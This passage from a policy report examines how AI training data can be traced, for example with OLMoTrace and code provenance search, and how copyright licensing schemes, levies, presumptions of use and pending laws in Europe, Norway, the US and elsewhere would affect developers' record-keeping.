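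OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that occur anywhere in the training data.
2. It keeps those made up of the least common words, at a rate of one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

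In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens. It ran on one server with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors, so cost is not a good reason for a large developer to refuse membership queries. For most pre-training documents, the user can also open the web address of the original page.

The public tool starts from a model's answer and shows only some of the matches. An auditor could instead search the underlying index directly for a benchmark question or a sentence from a virology paper and count how often it occurs. An auditor could not do this with a rights register, because it does not contain the training text.

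Liu and colleagues caution that a document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, and OLMoTrace found a line from the model's solution in the late-stage training data. But the line only calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. A textbook could easily contain the same line, so the match is poor evidence that the contest problem had leaked.

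OLMoTrace also misses text that the model has altered. Such changes are common in code, where a model may copy a function and rename its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tolerates them. The researchers worked with ten million pieces of code from The Stack v2, a training collection drawn from the Software Heritage archive.

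The method has two stages. A small neural network first converts the suspect code into 1,024 numbers, and a database returns the 100 pieces of code with the most similar numbers. A fingerprinting method called Winnowing then ranks those 100. It strips out spaces and comments, computes a hash for every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest hash from each group of four neighbouring ones. Two programs that share at least eight consecutive characters will therefore have a fingerprint in common. Winnowing is accurate by itself but too slow to search billions of files.

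Gurioli and colleagues tested the method on up to 100,000 pieces of code, with some of the names replaced by random strings. They scored it by the rank of the true source, giving 1 point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The two-stage search did about as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4 per cent better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. The test collection was small compared with the pool of GitHub code from which the Olmo 3 developers drew their training set, which has 167 million documents. A larger pool contains more near-copies that could outrank the true source.

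Near-copies also pose a problem in principle, because programmers constantly reuse each other's code. Many of the results the test counted as wrong were still very similar to the true source, according to an AI judge. When the search finds the right file, the metadata stored with it may include the programmer's name and the licence. Gurioli and colleagues do not treat a match as proof that the model memorised the file, and their search works only if the developer gives access to the training data.

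Even open data can leave some doubt about what a developer trained on. Duplicate passages are marked in the web portion of Dolma 3 Mix, but *SwaFlow* reports that there are no instructions for removing them. *SwaFlow*'s developers left the passages in, so their models learned from slightly different text from the Olmo models. The marked passages appear in 14.3 per cent of the web documents but make up only 1.63 per cent of their text.

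### Norway's experiments with licensed text

In 2023 the Norwegian government asked its National Library to find out whether copyrighted text would improve Norwegian language models, and to suggest how to pay for it. According to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the resulting project, Mímir, found that models were better when their training data included newspapers and books. Kopinor represents the people who would be paid, but the government took the result seriously enough to fund the newspaper licence, at 45 million kroner a year. Kopinor and the library have since negotiated a similar agreement for books, but the government's proposed 2027 budget contains no money for it.

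The National Library of Norway (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison with its first Borealis models, released in May 2026. They come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each size has a "full" and an "open" version. The library built both versions on Google's Gemma 3 and fine-tuned them on the same examples, but the full version had about 10,000 extra examples that used licensed newspaper articles to teach it to write headlines and opening paragraphs.

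The full models did slightly better on some measures. The library calls this encouraging but expects larger differences only after pre-training on the licensed text. Because so little material was added, random variation between training runs could also explain some of the improvement.

An organisation that holds the text can train one model with a group of documents and another without it, then compare the two. *Deep Ignorance* used this approach to study the effect of removing text about biological threats. A register of owners could help define the group, for example by listing every article from one publisher, but it doesn't contain the text needed to train the models.

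Like most comparisons of fine-tuned models, this one doesn't account for the data Google used to train Gemma, which shaped both versions. That data may include some of the same newspaper articles, and the licence expressly excludes such earlier training.

Outside auditors have limited access. The agreement does not let the National Library of Norway share its newspaper collection with third parties without the rights holders' consent, although it makes some provision for Norwegian universities. The library also requires users of the models to agree not to recreate training material intentionally. This condition protects publishers, but it could deter researchers from testing whether a model reproduces private information from its training data.

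The licence has produced few records. It requires the library to give Kopinor information about the dataset to help divide the money, but leaves the details to a further agreement. The payments do not depend on which articles the library used. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that publishers keep half and most of the rest goes to the newspapers' writers, who divide each paper's share equally. Dag Idar Tryggestad, the leader of the journalists' union, told Greger that dividing the money more individually would need its own staff and cost millions of kroner.

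## How different legal schemes would affect record-keeping

Norway's National Library pays the same for its newspaper licence whichever articles it trains on, so neither side needs a list of articles to settle the bill. A streaming service has to list the songs it plays because the list determines who gets the money. This suggests that creators can be paid under a law on AI and copyright without anyone having a reason to keep a training record, if a developer would owe the same amount and face the same risk in court whichever items it trained on.

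| Scheme | What the developer owes | Does it depend on the items used? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Whatever the contract sets | Only if the contract makes it |
| Extended collective licence | A negotiated fee that also covers non-members | Not if the fee is flat, except for works whose owners opt out |
| Mandatory blanket licence | A share of revenue | No |
| Levy | A share of revenue | No |
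| Presumption of use | Damages, unless the developer shows it did not use the work | Yes |

### Voluntary and extended licences

A contract can require any record the two sides agree on, but it binds only the developers who sign it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes a Dutch language model whose developers use only licensed material. They have to know which permission covers each text, so they need a partial record even though, according to the post, the payments work much like a levy. The post also notes that a contract cannot force large commercial developers to take part. Voluntary licensing may therefore produce the best records for the models that least concern copyright owners.

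It also misses many owners. Wolters Kluwer notes that independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join a scheme, while large developers can deal directly with large owners. A British Film Institute study counted more than 79 such deals between March 2023 and February 2025.

An extended collective licence would also cover owners who never joined the licensing body. In November 2024 Spain became the first EU country to publish a draft of such a licence for generative AI. The government withdrew it two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations, Wolters Kluwer reports. Under the draft, a developer would have had ten working days to "cease using" a work after its owner opted out.

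That deadline would have encouraged record-keeping even with a flat fee. If Ana withdrew her lyrics, the developer would have to find every copy in its datasets, including copies from fan sites that didn't name her, and know which models it had trained on them. The draft did not specify what a developer should do about a model already on the market.

Direct deals are another reason to identify works. A developer that has already paid a publisher would not want to pay again through the collective licence. The Mechanical Licensing Collective prevents such double payment for streaming by matching the songs covered by direct deals and subtracting them from the bill. An AI licence could do the same only if somebody listed the works.

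European law would limit how much of this a national licence could achieve. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the licence would apply only in the country that created it and, as in Denmark, only to works whose owners had opted out of the mining exception. Those owners are probably also the most likely to opt out of the licence. A developer could also face a different licence, with different reporting rules, for the same dataset in each country.

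### Mandatory licences and levies

A December 2025 working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposes a mandatory payment by developers, linked to revenue. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* reports that collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rights holders. This would give owners a good reason to register, so India might end up with much better records of who owns what, though not of what developers had used.

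Mandatory licences also have to pass the three-step test in the Berne Convention. An exception to copyright must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner. Wolters Kluwer doubts that one licence could satisfy the test and also give developers enough legal certainty. A licence narrow enough to pass might require more records, because a developer would have to show that each item fell within its limits.

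The *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief*, a British proposal from the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute, would combine a compulsory licence with separate training data disclosures and an audit body. If the licence fee depended only on revenue, the record of training data would have to come entirely from the disclosure rules.

The most detailed recent proposal for a levy is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), which the European think tank published in November. It would work as follows:

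1. A company becomes liable when it sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it trained the model.
2. It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single European fund.
3. In exchange, owners can no longer reserve publicly available works from training. Content behind a paywall stays outside the scheme, and developers still need a licence for it.
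4. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

Suppose the rate is 2 per cent and a developer earns €500 million from access to its models in the EU. It would owe €10 million whether it trained on a million web pages or four billion, and whether or not any of them quoted Ana's lyrics. An inspector checking the payment would need the company's accounts but not its datasets.

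The levy could reduce the records developers keep. Developers currently have to check for opt-outs, and a dated log of those checks would help an auditor. If owners could no longer opt out, developers would have little reason to keep the log. They would still want some evidence about sources, for example to show that an article came from an open website rather than from behind a paywall. A company that claimed to owe nothing because it had trained only on private, licensed files would also have to prove it.

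Collecting societies would still need a way to divide the money. They could use sales figures or surveys, as many societies for text already do, or ask developers which works they had used. The answers would not affect a developer's bill, so it would have no financial reason to answer or to lie.

There is also an economic argument for dividing the money equally. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that trains an AI system on two creators' work and sells the output alongside it. Under equal shares, the weaker creator stays on the platform and keeps supplying data, even after AI has taken all of that creator's sales. If payments instead depend on how much each creator's work improves the system, a creator whose work contributes little may leave. A government that wanted many people to take part might therefore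 choose equal shares, which require no measurement of individual works.

Some developers favour a levy. Mistral, the French AI company, called for a European one earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted it while writing the proposal. A levy would give Mistral a predictable cost and legal certainty, so its support does not show that it wants to avoid keeping records. Creative Commons favours a version that would not require even a list of owners, because creators would have no individual right to payment and the money would support openly available information.

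### Presuming that a developer used a work

Copyright owners normally have to prove that a developer copied their work, but the developer holds most of the evidence. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose full transparency duties for developers. If a developer failed to meet them, a court would presume infringement unless the developer showed otherwise, according to Wolters Kluwer.

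A French bill sponsored by Senator Laure Darcos would create a presumption of use, not of infringement. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes the bill's single article, under which a civil court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if any sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible.

If a songwriter sues a developer after its chatbot produces two lines of her song, a court can order the developer to hand over whatever training record it has. The likely result depends on what each side has to prove.

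| | The developer used the song | The developer did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has to prove use; record exists | Ana proves it | The developer disproves it |
| Ana has to prove use; no record | Ana may fail | Ana probably fails |
| Court presumes use; record exists | Ana wins the point | The developer disproves it |
| Court presumes use; no record | Ana wins the point | Ana still wins the point |

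Usually the rightsholder must prove that a developer trained on a song, so a training record hurts a developer that used the song and does little for one that didn't. If the law instead presumes that the song was used, a record lets a developer that didn't use it rebut the presumption, and makes no difference to one that did. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but this gives it no reason to create that evidence.

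A presumption could also lead developers to keep broader records than a licence would. A developer cannot predict who will sue, so it would have to log blogs and forum posts as well as the works that collecting societies represent. An auditor could then search that log for virology papers or benchmark questions.

Opponents argue that developers could not prove that they had not used a work. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article, warns that the French bill would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The objection about proof is strongest for models that developers have already trained without keeping records. It also applies to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model and has no records of the pre-training.

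For new models, a complete log would usually let a developer prove that it had not trained on a particular work. The developer could search the log for Ana's lyrics and report no match, although the search might miss a translation or a loose paraphrase. The court would also have to believe that the log was complete. Under a presumption, the developer benefits from any record that appears to clear it, including one from which it has quietly removed the song. Depositing a copy with a third party would protect only against later deletions.

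The legal effect of a presumption of use depends on whether training needs permission. In the *Like Company* case, Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, but he analysed them anyway. In his opinion, training involves copying, but applying the mining exception to it would neither conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice owners. If the Court eventually agrees, proof of use will not help an owner who never opted out. Two more Hungarian cases about generative AI and copyright are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

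The French Senate passed the Darcos bill unanimously in April, according to Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports that a National Assembly committee approved a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day the full Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had campaigned against the bill and said he preferred a tax.

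The European Parliament also wants the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage opt-outs and help copyright owners and developers agree voluntary licences. The office could then hold useful records of refusals and permissions, but not of which works developers had used for training.

### Whether licensing can work at this scale

Sag (2026) accepts in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing sometimes works for millions of rights, as it does at the music society ASCAP, but argues that it "simply won't scale into the billions". He expects a licensing market for concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, but not for the rest of the web.

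A rough calculation supports him. Dolma 3 Mix, the open pre-training collection, contains roughly 3.7 billion documents. If a developer paid $1 billion for them, the payment would average about 27 cents per document, and finding the person who wrote an old forum post would usually cost more than that.

Gervais and Finlay would see such tiny payments as a reason for collective AI licences, which they favour. The developer does not have to find Ana, because her society already has her address.

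This suits works that a collecting society represents, but it does not help with a forum post whose author has probably never heard of such a society. An extended licence could give permission to use the post, but somebody would still have to find the author to pay them. That would be much harder than the Mechanical Licensing Collective's task of matching registered songs.

Supporters can reply that a licence does not have to cover everything. Societies could license books, journals and newspapers, while exceptions or fair use covered the remaining web pages. Sag's argument doesn't rule this out, and his example of Reddit shows that buyers will pay for some sources. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much licensing should cover. Licensing looks workable for much of professional publishing, but not as the sole legal basis for training on the web.

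Wolters Kluwer suggests that automation could extend the reach of licensing. Online advertising systems already handle billions of tiny transactions a day, and similar software could attach standard licence terms to works and log their use. But while an advertiser and a website can both count an advertisement when it appears, a web page's owner cannot see a training run and would have only the developer's count.

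Keeping a training record is much easier than licensing everything in it, because a developer can log a file without knowing who owns it. A 32-byte hash for each document in Dolma 3 Mix would take up about 120 gigabytes. Web addresses, dates and notes on filtering would add more, but the total would still be small compared with the text. The difficulty of paying billions of owners is therefore a poor reason not to record which files were used.

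### Fair use and the US government's intervention

Developers have less reason to buy a licence if a court is likely to let them train without one. In a simplified model, a licence bought only for legal protection is worth at most *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of losing in court and *D* is the cost of losing. If losing would cost $1.5 billion, the licence is worth up to $600 million when the chance of losing is 40 per cent, and up to $150 million when it is 10 per cent. Any record-keeping terms make the licence even less attractive.

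American courts have not agreed on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. Shimel, who runs a technology publisher and wants AI companies to pay, compares the main decisions in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026).

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, training on purchased books was fair use, but the claims over pirated downloads went ahead.
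- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors had too little evidence that its models would dilute the market for their books. The judge warned that better evidence could change the result.
- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected fair use. Ross had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing research service.

The *Bartz* ruling gives developers less reason to license books but more reason to record where each copy came from, because a developer that can show it bought its books has a better defence than one that cannot. The ruling gives them no similar reason to record whether a copy was filtered out or which model was trained on it.

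On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice urged the court hearing *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI to treat training as fair use. Its main economic argument, as reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), was that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, so requiring the fees would leave those companies in control of the market. The department also warned that paid licensing would disadvantage American developers against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It took "no position" on whether a licensing regime would be feasible.

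The concern about competition is reasonable for a large upfront fee but weaker for a fee based on revenue, because a start-up with few customers would pay little. The second argument depends on where the duty applies. Open Future's levy, for instance, would charge foreign and European companies alike for access they sell in the EU.

The court does not have to follow the department, and the US government is divided. The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that training does not automatically qualify as fair use. Fischer and Flynn (2026) write in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that the filing surprised key agencies. Even so, a developer deciding whether to buy a licence now has a reason to lower its estimate of *p* and to wait for the ruling before signing.

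Shimel reports that the White House's policy framework of March 2026 would let Congress help set up collective licensing but advises it not to decide when developers need a licence. American collecting societies could end up with legal permission to negotiate without any developers being required to negotiate with them.

### Reviews and bills in progress

The European Commission is considering changes to the EU's copyright rules. On 29 September 2026, it opened a consultation on AI and three other subjects, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission wants to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI developers to use protected content. Open Future argues that these aims conflict and that a levy could serve both. Creative Commons asked for better guidance on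 the existing summaries of training data. French rights holders pressed President Macron to support a European initiative (Burnod, 2026, in *IA et droit d’auteur*).

The British government published a report in March 2026 and postponed most decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) explains that the government intends to leave licensing to the market and no longer prefers an exception with an opt-out, though it has not ruled one out. Rights holders want mandatory, detailed disclosure of the works that developers train on, whereas AI companies prefer high-level disclosure under industry-led rules. The government plans to hold more discussions and develop best practices, so for now British law gives developers no new reason to keep an itemised record.

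An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the government make it easier for creators to get paid when companies train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for non-compliance. It also called for transparency about training data, according to *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026). The committee did not explain how payment would work. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, wrote to the prime minister to oppose statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas, which it understood the government to be considering. Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

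Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against several AI developers. Bansal observes that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead for a price, while the plaintiffs would argue that it needed consent. The lawyers would also need evidence linking the developers to their clients' works, but a revenue-based payment scheme could run without it.

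Two bills in the US Congress would require disclosure without requiring a licence. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their works demand information through an administrative subpoena. The CLEAR Act would make developers file detailed notices about copyrighted training material with the Copyright Office, and these notices would feed a public database. Shimel notes that neither bill has become law.

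The TRAIN Act would work much like a membership query, but only for copyright owners, so a safety researcher could not use it to look for somebody else's virology paper. The CLEAR Act's database would be open to everyone, but deciding what to list would be difficult because copyright protects most web pages automatically and few of them have a registered title. A developer could list the works it recognised and leave out most of the collection.

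### A direct duty to keep training records

A law could avoid that difficulty by making developers record every file, whether or not anyone holds copyright in it. Existing rules require much less. Kochetkov did not find even a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that they had trained on the authors' works.

A direct legal duty to keep records would require developers to log every training file and deposit a sealed copy of the log before releasing the model. The log would include public-domain books, text generated by other models and web pages whose authors can't be found. The duty would not depend on anyone's right to payment, so it would still apply if courts ruled that training is fair use. If the law covered every model sold in a country, as the EU's AI Act does for models sold in the EU, developers could not avoid it by training elsewhere.

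Copyright would still affect how honestly developers kept the log, because the log could be used as evidence against them. Suppose leaving a collection of pirated books out of the log would save a developer $100 million in damages, and an auditor has a one-in-five chance of noticing the omission. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine is more than $500 million. In general, the fine has to be larger than *S* / *q*, where *S* is the saving and *q* is the chance of detection.

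Legislators could reduce *S* by barring copyright owners from using the log in court. Developers would then have less reason to falsify it, but owners would lose evidence they badly want, and auditors would lose their best source of complaints about missing entries. Another option is for an independent body to hold the log and answer owners' queries with a yes or no. More people would check the log than under a ban, but developers would also have more reason to falsify it.

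Combining the duty with a levy would reduce the conflict. If developers had already paid for the right to train on public web pages, they could list those pages without inviting a lawsuit, though they would still have a motive to hide pirated or paywalled works. The European Parliament's presumption would make a missing record expensive, which would probably persuade more developers to keep a log. The levy would give them less reason to falsify it.

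Neither combination would give copyright owners a reason to check the entries that matter only for safety, so a regulator would have to pay someone to check them.
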